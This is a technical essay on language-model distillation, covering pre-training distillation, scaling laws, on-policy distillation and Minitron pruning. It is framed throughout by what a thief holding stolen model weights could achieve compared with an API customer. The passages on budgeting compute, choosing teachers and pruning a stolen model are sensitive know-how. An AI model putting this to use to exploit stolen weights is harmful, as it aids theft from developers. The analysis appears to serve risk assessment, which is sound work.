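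A thief could also try to match hidden states during pre-training. Guigon and colleagues tested this with a Gemma 3 teacher of 3.4 billion parameters and students of 123 and 735 million, on up to 168 billion tokens. In one version, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's middle layer first, then the teacher's probabilities. With the same settings, it predicted text slightly better than a student distilled on probabilities alone. In another version, the student learned both together and did about as well as with probabilities alone. Neither version consistently improved results on downstream tests. The researchers used only one of the teacher's layers, partly because full vectors take a lot of storage, so a thief with more resources might do better.

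Distillation may also help with reasoning more than factual recall. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports this result for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. That would make sense for small students, which have limited room for facts however good the teacher is.

### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts the student's cross-entropy $L_S$, which is its average loss on held-out text:

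$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde{L}_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $L_T$ is the teacher's loss. $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants that the researchers estimated from their data. The teacher's size and training data do not appear separately because in these experiments they affected the student only through $L_T$.

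The term after $L_T$ represents how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher. It shrinks if the student is larger or is trained on more text. A better teacher lowers $L_T$ but raises this second term. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for some models stronger than those used to fit it.

Busbridge and colleagues conclude that distillation is more efficient than ordinary training only under two conditions. One is that the student's budget of text or compute stays below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. A teacher can help a student learn faster but can't change what a network of that size can represent, so with enough text, an ordinarily trained model reaches the lowest loss possible for its size. A distilled student reaches that loss only if its teacher is well matched, and otherwise ends up slightly worse.

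The other condition is that the teacher already exists or will have other uses. The total compute is roughly

$$\text{Compute} \approx \underbrace{6N_S D_S}_{\text{training the student}} + \underbrace{2N_T D_S}_{\text{running the teacher}} + \underbrace{6N_T D_T}_{\text{training the teacher}}$$

where $N_T$ is the teacher's size and $D_T$ is the number of tokens it trained on. If someone has to pay for all three terms to produce a single student, they do better to spend everything on ordinary training. At very large budgets the two methods come out about even. If the teacher already exists, the last term disappears and distillation often wins.

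In an example from Busbridge and colleagues, a 10-billion-parameter student reaches a loss of 2.2 with about half the compute of ordinary training, and a 500-million-parameter student reaches 2.4 with about three-quarters. They say these figures include the compute used to train the teacher. That contradicts their own conclusion for cases where the teacher's training is counted, so the figures presumably apply to a teacher that already exists.

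### The thief's budget

Someone who steals a model meets the second condition, because somebody else has paid to train it. Suppose the stolen model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and its developer trained it on 20 trillion tokens. The thief wants to train a 2-billion-parameter student on 2 trillion tokens. If training the student takes one unit of compute, training the teacher took 500 units, which the developer supplied. The thief still needs about 17 units to run the teacher over the student's corpus.

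Stealing the teacher therefore saves most of the compute, but distillation still takes a lot. With those 18 units, the thief could instead train the student on about 35 trillion tokens of ordinary text, two and a half times as much as Google used for its largest Gemma 3 model. Finding that much good text would be difficult, so the teacher may still be worth running. The thief can also save the teacher's probabilities and use them for several students. Busbridge and colleagues' analysis suggests that a thief with a choice of teachers would do better with a fairly small one trained on a very large amount of text, because it takes less compute to run than a larger teacher of the same quality.

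The student's threshold is harder to estimate. Google trained its 2-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule of thumb for compute-efficient training is 20. Ordinary training should catch up with distillation first when a small student is trained on a very large amount of text. Google's published comparison stops at 500 billion tokens, a quarter of what the released model was trained on, and Busbridge and colleagues' experiments stop at about the same point. It is therefore unclear how much of the gain is left at 2 trillion. Busbridge and colleagues suggest that distilling first and switching to ordinary training later may work better than either alone, and a thief could do that too.

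These results measure how well the student predicts text, though a thief cares more about what the student can do. Busbridge and colleagues found that most downstream scores followed the loss closely, but they trained on a single English web corpus, and most of their models scored close to chance on MMLU and school maths problems. A formula fitted to such models is therefore weak evidence of how well distillation passes on a frontier model's reasoning.

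A thief who copies a model from the servers that run it would probably get the version that customers use. The developer will have trained that version further to hold conversations and follow instructions, which may make it worse at predicting ordinary web pages. The developer still has the earlier version and can use that as the teacher instead.

Anyone who downloads a large open-weight model also has a teacher they didn't pay to train. For pre-training a small student, stealing a frontier model therefore helps only to the extent that it is a better teacher than the free one. The Gemma 4 report reproduces a June 2026 leaderboard in which people compared chatbots' answers without knowing which model wrote them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1508 points, and the best open-weight model in the table, GLM 5.1, had 1475. A 33-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, though ratings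 like these probably understate the lead on difficult tasks.

### The capacity gap

That extra benefit could be small or even negative because of the capacity gap. In Busbridge and colleagues' formula, a stronger teacher produces a worse student when the student's growing failure to imitate it outweighs the teacher's improvement. The gap depends on how well each model learns as well as on its size, so a teacher can become too strong for a student just by training on more text.

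They explain the effect with a simplified mathematical model. For example, suppose the target has three components, with strengths 3, 4 and 12, and the student can represent only the first two. The square root of the sum of the squared strengths can't exceed 6.5 for each teacher or 5 for the student.

- A small teacher that also represents only the first two components learns them exactly, as 3 and 4. Its error is the missing 12. The student copies it and has the same error.
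- A larger teacher represents all three, but it has to halve them to 1.5, 2 and 6 to stay within its budget. Its error falls to 6.5. The student copies the 1.5 and the 2, and its own error rises to about 12.3.

The larger teacher is the better model, but it uses part of its budget on something the student can't learn. The analogy with language models is loose, because a frontier model probably predicts easy text at least as well as a small model does. In the real experiments, however, students matched their teachers' probabilities less closely as the teachers improved.

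Lu and Liu's results show a similar pattern. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the 1.7-billion-parameter student gained 4.3% in benchmark accuracy when the teacher had trained on 30 billion tokens, but 2.8% when it had trained on 300 billion. A teacher of the student's own size, trained on 300 billion tokens, helped it as much as any larger teacher did. In a separate test with every model trained on 50 billion tokens, a 700-million-parameter student gained 2.7% from a 3.8-billion-parameter teacher and 1.9% from an 8-billion-parameter one. These differences are small, and Lu and Liu describe the benchmark scores as noisy. Perplexity on text from other sources is less noisy, and the gain there also fell, from 8.9% to 7.2%, when the 8-billion-parameter teacher had trained on 300 billion tokens instead of 30 billion.

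The two groups disagree about how to predict a good match between teacher and student. In Busbridge and colleagues' experiments, the teacher's loss was enough to predict one. Lu and Liu found that this holds for text like the training corpus, but on other text a smaller teacher can be more useful than a larger one with a lower loss. They also got better students by mixing the teacher's probabilities with ordinary training on the actual next token, while Busbridge and colleagues found that the mixture made little difference.

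Stronger teachers become more useful as the student trains on more text. Google DeepMind trained the same student with a small teacher and with a large one, varying the length of training. The small teacher gave better results in short runs, and the large one did in long runs. Google suspects that many reports of the capacity gap come from experiments that were too short, where a weak teacher helps mainly by keeping the student from overfitting its limited data. Lu and Liu's main experiments used about 30 training tokens per student parameter, so they may be an example.

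Applying these results to a student of 1 or 2 billion parameters learning from a frontier model is extrapolation. Google's 35-to-1 ratio of teacher to student size is already large for a published test, and a stolen model could be hundreds of times the size of the student. Google's smallest student still did better with a teacher than without one, so a frontier teacher would probably help too, at least with a moderate amount of text. It is much less certain that it would help more than a free 30-billion-parameter model. I expect the difference to be small for a student of this size and larger for one with 10 or 30 billion parameters.

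A thief could reduce the problem by distilling through a model of intermediate size, as earlier researchers cited by Busbridge and colleagues did. For example, the thief could train a 30-billion-parameter student first and use it to teach a 2-billion one. This takes more compute, and it isn't clear how much of the frontier model's advantage would remain after two steps. On-policy distillation might behave differently. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar limit on how much a stronger teacher helps there, but warns against applying formulas from one kind of training to another.

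### Scoring text that already exists

Gemma's method needs a teacher that can process text it didn't write and give its next-token probabilities at every position. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute these efficiently. Gemma 2 processes up to 8,192 tokens at a time, and a teacher with the same limit computes its predictions for all 8,192 positions in a single pass. The training corpus for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model had 2 trillion tokens.

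A text-only API can't supply these probability distributions, and the workaround of sending a passage one prefix at a time is impractical at this scale. One passage of 8,192 tokens would take 8,192 requests with an average length of about 4,100 tokens, or about 34 million tokens of input. Each request would return only one sampled token, which is a guess at the next token when the real one is already in the passage.

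An API customer who wants to influence a student's pre-training therefore has to buy new text from the teacher. None of the pre-training experiments above compares training on new text with having the teacher score existing text, so the size of the thief's advantage in pre-training is unknown. The customer can also skip pre-training by fine-tuning one of Google's small published Gemma models on text from an API. That model has already learned from a larger teacher's probabilities over trillions of tokens.

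## Qwen3: a teacher that scores the student's own answers

In Google's pre-training method, the teacher scores existing text such as web pages. Alibaba's Qwen team applies similar scoring later in training, to answers the student has just written. This is on-policy distillation, which MiniLLM and GKD tested on older models. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025), it gave an 8-billion-parameter student better results than reinforcement learning gave the same student, using about a tenth of the GPU time. Experiments in 2026 showed that the method can fail even when the teacher is clearly stronger than the student.

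After pre-training, Qwen put its 235-billion and 32-billion-parameter models through four more training stages. Two of these stages used reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward, for example by reaching the correct answer. Six smaller models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, instead trained on answers from larger teachers and then went through on-policy distillation with the 32-billion or 235-billion model as the teacher.

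Other developers have adopted the method. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialised teachers in this way, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026). Qwen still credited distillation from large models for its small vision-language models in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

### One training step

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) includes code for a simple version. The student answers a batch of prompts, and the teacher scores the finished answers in a single pass. Each token's reward $r_t$ is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's. After the student is updated, it answers new prompts.

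With the sampled answers held fixed, the student's parameters move in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_S(y_t \mid c_t)\Big]$$

The average of the reward $r_t$ over all the tokens the student might have drawn at one position equals minus the reverse KL divergence. It is therefore never above zero, and it is zero only when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

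Suppose the prompt is "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" and the student writes "First add 5 and 2 to get 7, then multiply by 3 to get 21." The right answer is 11. With invented probabilities, some of the rewards might be:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "First" | 50% | 40% | −0.22 |
| "add" | 60% | 2% | −3.40 |
| "7" | 98% | 99% | +0.01 |
| "21" | 95% | 97% | +0.02 |

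Nearly all the penalty falls on "add", where the student chose the wrong operation. "21" gets no penalty because it follows from what the student had already written. RL would give the whole answer one low reward without locating the mistake.

Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern in a real answer to a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave the worst scores to tokens that began a misguided line of reasoning, but did not penalise the wrong final answer.

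A student trained on the teacher's finished answers would rarely see "First add 5 and 2" in this context, because the teacher rarely writes it. SFT would make "multiply" more likely and "add" therefore less likely, but it would not show the student how to continue after "add". On-policy training can teach the student to recover from such a mistake. If the teacher gives "Wait" a high probability after a flawed step, the student gets a positive reward when it happens to write "Wait" there. As the student improves, it makes different mistakes, and the training text changes accordingly.

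### Qwen's comparison with reinforcement learning

Qwen took an 8-billion-parameter student that had already trained on teachers' answers. It trained one copy further with RL and another with on-policy distillation, using only maths and code prompts:

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 42.8 | 92.4 | 42.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
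| … then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 94.8 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| … then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 97.0 | 60.3 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

AIME is an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. MATH-500 contains easier maths problems, LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks, and GPQA-Diamond contains difficult science questions. On-policy distillation scored higher than RL on all five.

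The 32-billion-parameter model scores 81.4 on AIME 2024, and the 235-billion-parameter model scores 85.7. Qwen does not specify which of them taught this student. On-policy distillation closed about 73% of the gap between student and teacher if it was the smaller model, or 63% if it was the larger.

The GPU hours cover only the final stage and exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which had also gone through RL. Qwen could spread that compute over six students, and a thief would not have to train the teacher at all.

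An API customer could use the methods in the first two rows of this table, since RL needs no teacher when software can check the answers, as it can for most maths and code. The benefit of access to the teacher's probabilities would then be 2 to 10 points on these benchmarks and a large saving in compute. The benefit could be greater for tasks without an automatic check, where RL is harder to use. But Qwen did not test the obvious alternative for a customer, buying more text and continuing with SFT.

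### What Thinking Machines Lab measured and what it extrapolated

Thinking Machines Lab tried to estimate how much text that would take. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, which had only been pre-trained, on a teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts. The student's measured score on AIME 2024 was 60%. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts with four answers to each, raised the measured score to 70%.

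The cost of reaching 70% by SFT is an extrapolation. In the lab's runs, the score rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending that line gives 70% at about 2 million prompts, but the lab did not train such a student. It calculated the compute for the two routes from 60% to 70% as follows:

| Route | Score of 70% | Teacher's compute (10²⁰ operations) | Student's compute (10²⁰ operations) |
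| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-policy distillation | measured | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| SFT on about 1.6 million more prompts | extrapolated | 34 | 15 |

On-policy distillation takes about a ninth of the compute if the teacher's answers already exist, as they did here, and about a thirtieth if someone has to generate them. The lab also suggests that it takes an eighteenth of the GPU hours, because the teacher's scoring is easy to spread over many GPUs. All three ratios depend on the extrapolated line. The lab did not repeat the RL run either, and took its score and compute figure from Qwen.

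The line could underestimate the saving if gains from SFT level off before 70%, or overestimate it if training on better text reaches 70% with fewer prompts. Text alone can take a student of this size past 70%. The lab cites an 8-billion-parameter model that scores 86%, which DeepSeek trained on its own model's answers to an undisclosed number of prompts.

The lab presents Qwen3-32B as the teacher and counts that model's compute, but it used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. The teacher was therefore the same size as the student and had started from the same base model. Qwen's original experiment is the better evidence of how well a small student learns from a much larger model.

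A separate experiment compared on-policy distillation with RL. The lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, whereas RL had taken 70. The lab estimates that distillation used 50 to 100 times less compute. A copy trained on a single maths problem for 20 steps, with 256 answers per step, nearly matched the teacher. So behaviour that took RL a long time to find can take very little compute to copy, at least between models that began with identical weights. A thief's student would usually have different weights and a different design from its teacher.

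### Stronger teachers that do not help

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each of two teachers. DeepSeek had already trained the student on answers from its R1 model. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same student after further RL. The other, a 7-billion-parameter model from the same DeepSeek training programme as the student, scored slightly higher than JustRL on maths. The student closed more than 80% of the gap to JustRL when trained with it, but did not improve with the larger teacher.

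They then made JustRL the student. When the teacher was an earlier version of JustRL, the student lost everything it had gained from RL. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher, it fell to about the same level, even though that teacher scored higher than JustRL. On-policy distillation makes the student's token choices more like the teacher's, which doesn't necessarily improve its answers.

Li and colleagues infer two conditions for success from these results. First, the teacher and student need compatible reasoning patterns, which the researchers measure by how many of the student's 16 most likely next tokens are also among the teacher's. This overlap rose from 72% to 91% in a successful run but hardly changed in a failed one. Second, the teacher must have learned something that the student has not already been taught. Two models trained on the same data can have different benchmark scores and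 still give almost the same next-token probabilities when continuing the student's text.

*Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* reports a similar split across seven student-teacher pairings in maths and code, each trained for 200 steps. Students closed 70.7% and 77.4% of the gap to their teacher when it was an RL-trained version of themselves, and 13.0% to 47.5% when it was a larger model. By the end of training, the loss had fallen by 25% on average with the larger teachers, compared with 96% with the RL-trained ones. A gradient-size measure of the learning signal dropped about tenfold while most of the disagreement between student and teacher remained. The measure is noisy, and the researchers do not claim to know why the signal fades.

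These percentages make larger teachers look worse than they were:

| Student | Larger teacher | Gain in points | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B | 0.8 | 13.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | 2.1 | 14.3% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | R1-Distill 7B | 2.8 | 15.6% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Skywork 7B (7B model after RL) | 6.3 | 20.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B after maths RL | 22.8 | 47.5% |

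The last gain is the biggest of all seven runs, including those with a teacher of the student's own size. In the first three rows, teacher and student had already learned from the same source, so there may have been little left to pass on. Qwen had distilled its 1.7-, 4- and 14-billion-parameter models from the same larger ones, and both R1-Distill models had trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This should matter less for a thief, whose student would not normally have learned from the stolen model before. Incompatible habits are a greater concern, because the student would probably come from another model family.

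One possible remedy is to start with SFT on the teacher's text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter base model on 200,000 teacher answers before on-policy distillation, and it finished well ahead of a copy that skipped this stage. It had also received much more training, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of compatibility. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* found no benefit from starting with SFT. Its two students finished at 40.2% and 22.6% with SFT first, and at 42.7% and 22.7% without it. Those students had already been extensively fine-tuned, which may explain the different result.

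Li and colleagues also improved results by using the prompts and prompt wording from the teacher's training. The developer has these, but a thief who copied only the weights does not.

### Weaker supervision in long answers

As a student's answer gets longer, it tends to become less like what the teacher would have written. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them at various points and had the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but 2 points higher when it took over after 16,000. Answers this long probably come from problems the student was struggling with, so the teacher's advantage may shrink more slowly in ordinary answers.

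*Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline with a 32-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.5-billion-parameter student. The teacher also became less certain about the next token. This weakens training directly, because when the teacher gives many tokens similar probabilities, the student learns little about which one to prefer.

Both groups varied the maximum length of the answers used for training. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that results improved from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, levelled off at around 16,000 and got worse at 39,000. Li and colleagues got their best results at 3,000 and 7,000 tokens, and training became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. The instability started at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning as training went on.

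This does not limit students to short answers. Li and colleagues usually trained students on answers of up to about 7,000 tokens, and the students still improved on tests that allowed almost 32,000. It could be a bigger problem for agents that take hundreds of actions, which neither group tested.

Liu, Lou and colleagues propose adding a reward for tokens that leave the teacher confident about what comes next. For a 7-billion-parameter student, this raised the average score on six maths and code benchmarks by 2.57 points over ordinary on-policy distillation. The gain was 4.92 points on AIME 2026 with answers of up to 39,000 tokens. The method considers several alternatives to the student's token and needs the teacher's highest next-token probability after each one. Someone who runs the teacher can compute these probabilities together by changing which tokens the model attends to.

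### Collapse and uncorrected mistakes

Sometimes training makes the student much more verbose. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher to train a 1.7-billion-parameter base model. On AIME problems, 99.4% of the trained student's answers reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens, and 38% were severely repetitive. For the teacher's own answers, the figures were 2.1% and zero. The student's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 5.4%.

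The training loss looked normal throughout because the student was maximising its reward. Cui and colleagues had scored the untrained student's answers and found that those with the highest average reward were long, repetitive and almost always wrong. This is probably because text becomes easy to predict once it has repeated several times. The teacher then gives a high probability to another repetition, even though it would not have started the loop.

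Excluding answers that hit the length limit raised average accuracy on four maths tests from 10.2% to 13.2%. Starting from a student already trained with SFT avoided the collapse altogether and reached 16.4%. An unattended run could easily go wrong this way, but a competent thief could spot the problem by reading a few answers.

The method's ability to correct mistakes is also limited. In the arithmetic example, the teacher gives "add" a low score but then gives high scores to everything that follows from it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when most of the training text follows from a mistake in *Correcting or Continuing?*. They used a 4-billion-parameter teacher and selected 904 maths problems that a 1.7-billion-parameter student usually or often got wrong. The student's probabilities moved closer to the teacher's, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell. When they did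 not select for failures, the same software improved a weaker student from 43.6% to 48.2% on school maths problems.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. All eight main variants did worse than the untrained student, but some were not on-policy distillation. The test had only 30 problems, and three runs of one variant changed the score by −20.0, −6.7 and 0 points. Training should probably include plenty of problems the student can already solve some of the time.

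### Whether the student learns anything new

Qwen claims that on-policy distillation expands what the student can do, while RL only makes it more reliable. Its evidence is the share of problems that the student solves at least once in 64 attempts. On-policy distillation raised this from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, and RL left both figures unchanged. Each exam has 30 problems, so each gain amounts to one more problem solved.

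Cui and colleagues checked the claim more thoroughly with two successful runs on AIME problems from 2024 to 2026. They drew 256 answers per problem from the student before and after training. For each problem that only the trained student had solved, they drew 768 more answers from the untrained one and reviewed the solutions by hand. No problem remained that only the trained student could solve. The untrained student solved 73 of the 90 problems at least once, and the two trained students solved 65 and 63. The drop is hard to interpret because the trained students did not get the extra attempts.

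However, both teachers in this test were RL-trained versions of the 1.5-billion-parameter student, so they may have had no new abilities to teach, whereas a frontier model would have many. Even with a frontier teacher, on-policy distillation can only reward tokens that the student generates. Thinking Machines Lab therefore describes SFT as making new behaviour possible and on-policy distillation as selecting among behaviours the student already has. If that is right, a student learns new skills mainly from the teacher's text, which an API customer can buy, and the teacher's scores then make the student use those skills more consistently.

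### One probability per token

The simplest version of on-policy distillation needs only the probability the teacher assigns to each token the student writes. That is one number per token, while full logits would supply more than a hundred thousand in many current models.

Qwen matched the student's logits to the teacher's, but the extra information seems to add little. Li and colleagues got about the same results from scoring only the token the student sampled as from scoring the student's 4, 16 or 64 most likely tokens. Scoring only the most likely token did worse, because it ignores the other choices the student might make. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes training software that avoids sending unnecessary probabilities from the teacher to the student.

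The method may not need even one precise number. In *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, Lin, Long and colleagues (2026) replaced $r_t$ with +1 when the teacher's probability was higher than the student's and −1 when it was lower. Across seven pairs of models, average scores stayed within about one point of the standard method's, and in one pair the average rose from 64.1 to 65.1. In that pair, training on under 1.5% of the tokens also worked, as long as the teacher gave those tokens a much higher probability than the student did. Finding them still requires comparing the two models' probabilities at every position.

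A text-only API does not supply even this comparison. If the API allows it, a customer could approximate the comparison by requesting several next tokens after each prefix of the student's answer. Ten samples would usually be enough to show that the teacher is unlikely to produce "add" in the arithmetic example. But the compute figures from Thinking Machines Lab imply that its teacher scored about 1.3 billion tokens. Covering every position would take at least that many requests. With an average of around 2,000 tokens of preceding text in each, the input would total well over 2 trillion tokens.

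Someone with the weights can get the exact probabilities with little extra compute. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step on two Nvidia B200 GPUs took 868 seconds with one 4-billion-parameter teacher. A variant that ran three models instead, the largest with 8 billion parameters, took only 20% longer, because generating the student's answers took most of the time. A stolen frontier model would need more compute. If it used 100 billion parameters per token, scoring 1.3 billion tokens would take about three times as much compute as the student's part of the Thinking Machines run. That is still far less than the lab estimated SFT would need to reach the same score.

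An API customer can also use this method with an open-weight teacher, including Qwen3-32B itself. They could buy text from a frontier model for SFT, then download a weaker model to score the student's answers. The thief's advantage in this second stage depends on how much better the frontier model judges those answers than the open-weight model does, and the failures above show that a higher benchmark score doesn't guarantee better judging.

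## Minitron: cutting down the large model or training a fresh student

On-policy distillation improves the training a student gets. Someone with the teacher's weights can also give the student a better starting point by building it from parts of the teacher, an option no API offers. Nvidia's Minitron models, the best-documented example, needed far less training text than models of the same size trained from scratch. The saving shrinks as the student trains longer and, for some methods, as more of the teacher is cut away. A compact student of a frontier model would probably need deeper cuts than any tested in the experiments below.

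### How Minitron shrinks a model

In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) cut down Nemotron-4 15B, which Nvidia had trained on 8 trillion tokens, to models of about 8 billion and 4 billion parameters.

Each layer of such a model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and thousands of neurons, which process each token separately. Depth pruning removes whole layers. Width pruning keeps the layers but removes heads or neurons from them, or shortens the hidden state that passes between them.

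To decide what to remove, the researchers ran 1,024 samples of text through the model and measured how active each part was. If $a_{i,b,s}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ at token $s$ of sample $b$, and each sample has $n$ tokens, the neuron's importance is

$$F_i = \sqrt{\sum_b \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_s |a_{i,b,s}|\Big)^2}$$

With two samples, a neuron whose average activation is 3 in one and 4 in the other scores 5. A neuron with averages of 0.3 and 0.4 scores 0.5, so it is removed first. Attention heads and hidden-state entries get similar scores. For layers, one method deletes each layer in turn and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Another compares the vectors entering and leaving a layer, and treats the layer as dispensable if it barely changes their direction.

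Trimming then deletes the low-scoring rows and columns from the weight matrices. The final models had these shapes:

| | Nemotron-4 15B | Minitron 8B | Minitron 4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Length of hidden state | 6,144 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| Attention heads per layer | 48 | 48 | 24 |
| Neurons per layer | 24,576 | 16,384 | 9,216 |

Many other shapes fit the same parameter budget. The researchers considered 15 candidates for the larger model and 18 for the smaller, and briefly retrained each one before choosing, because the rankings kept changing for about the first 300 training steps.

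Pruning badly damages a model. In one test that narrowed the 15-billion-parameter model to 8 billion parameters, the forward KL divergence from the original was 6.33 after pruning and fell to 0.37 after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens. The retraining works like Gemma's pre-training. Each final Minitron model was trained on 94 billion tokens, about 1% of the number used to train the original.

### Logits against hidden states

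Since the student starts as part of the teacher, matching hidden states should be easier than usual. Muralidharan and colleagues tested whether it helps with a student that kept 16 of the teacher's 32 layers:

| What the student matched | Loss on held-out text |
| --- | --- |
| Logits (forward KL) | 2.155 |
| Logits, word embeddings and hidden states, third-last layer to third-last layer | 2.141 |
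| Logits, word embeddings and hidden states, last layer to last layer | 2.180 |
| Logits, word embeddings and hidden states, teacher's 16th layer to student's last | 2.240 |
| Logits (reverse KL) | 2.665 |

Training the student to match the teacher's hidden states as well as its logits lowered the loss by less than 1% with the best choice of layers, and a poor choice made the student worse than one trained on logits alone. For a width-pruned student with 8 billion parameters, adding hidden states lowered the MMLU score from 58.3 to 58.0 after 18.9 billion tokens. Training on logits alone for 94 billion tokens raised it to 62.8. The researchers therefore recommend hidden states only for students that have lost many layers.

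Reverse KL did much worse here than forward KL, unlike in MiniLLM. This is probably because loss on held-out text penalises a student for missing plausible tokens, whereas MiniLLM was evaluated on whole answers.

Keeping only the teacher's 100 most likely tokens, or fewer, significantly reduced accuracy. Keeping more did no harm but did not improve on the full distribution either.

### Pruned and fresh students compared

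Muralidharan and colleagues also trained 4-billion-parameter models from different starting points. In the HellaSwag benchmark, a model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

| Starting point | Training | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random parameters | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random parameters | Ordinary | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
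| Pruned from 15B | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from 15B | Teacher's logits | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
| Pruned from Minitron 8B | Teacher's logits | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Pruning without distillation improved the HellaSwag score but left MMLU at the level of guessing. Distilling from the teacher's logits raised MMLU by 13 points. The table doesn't include a fresh student trained on the logits, so we can't tell how much of that gain depended on starting from the pruned model.

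The researchers treat training on 100 billion tokens with a teacher as equal in compute to training on 150 billion without one. By the rule of thumb used for Gemma, the distilled students used about 50% more compute than those trained without a teacher. This doesn't change the result much, because the fresh student trained on 400 billion tokens used more compute than either and still scored close to chance on MMLU.

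Two other tests bear on training a fresh student with distillation. In the first, an 8-billion-parameter model with random parameters, apparently given the same retraining on 1.8 billion tokens, reached a held-out loss of 3.95 (a perplexity of 52), against 2.05 (a perplexity of 8) for the width-pruned student. For the second, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) compared loss curves while reducing a 12-billion-parameter model to 8 billion. The pruned student had a significantly better starting point than the fresh one. But 1.8 billion tokens is very little training for a new model of this size, and the second comparison has no benchmark scores. Both tests show, as might be expected, that pruning gives a head start, but they provide little evidence of how long it lasts.

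At full scale, Minitron 8B scored 63.8 on MMLU and 51.3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Nemotron-3 8B, which Nvidia trained from scratch on 3.8 trillion tokens, scored 54.7 and 24.0. Nemotron-3 belongs to an older generation with different training data, so pruning can't account for the whole difference.

The last row of the table suggests that large reductions in size work better in two steps. Cutting down to the 8-billion-parameter model first added almost 5 points on MMLU, though the token count seems to leave out the training of that intermediate model. A thief with one very large model would have to make the intermediate ones, whereas a developer may already have a model of a suitable size to start from.

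### Pruning someone else's model

Nvidia had Nemotron-4's training data, which a thief would lack. In a follow-up, Sreenivas and colleagues pruned Mistral NeMo 12B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B using the published weights and Nvidia's own text. This is probably the closest published experiment to what a thief could do.

The original models were poor teachers on Nvidia's text, perhaps because its mix of tokens differed from that of their training data. The researchers therefore trained each teacher on about 100 billion tokens of the new text, a step they call teacher correction. This reduced the student's loss on held-out text by more than 6%, and it worked as well alongside distillation as before it. Teacher correction also requires the teacher's weights.

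| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral NeMo | 12.2 billion | not disclosed | 69.0 | 56.4 |
| … pruned by width | 8.4 billion | 380 billion | 69.5 | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 65.3 | 48.6 |
| … pruned by width | 4.5 billion | 94 billion | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| … pruned by depth | 4.5 billion | 94 billion | 58.7 | 16.8 |

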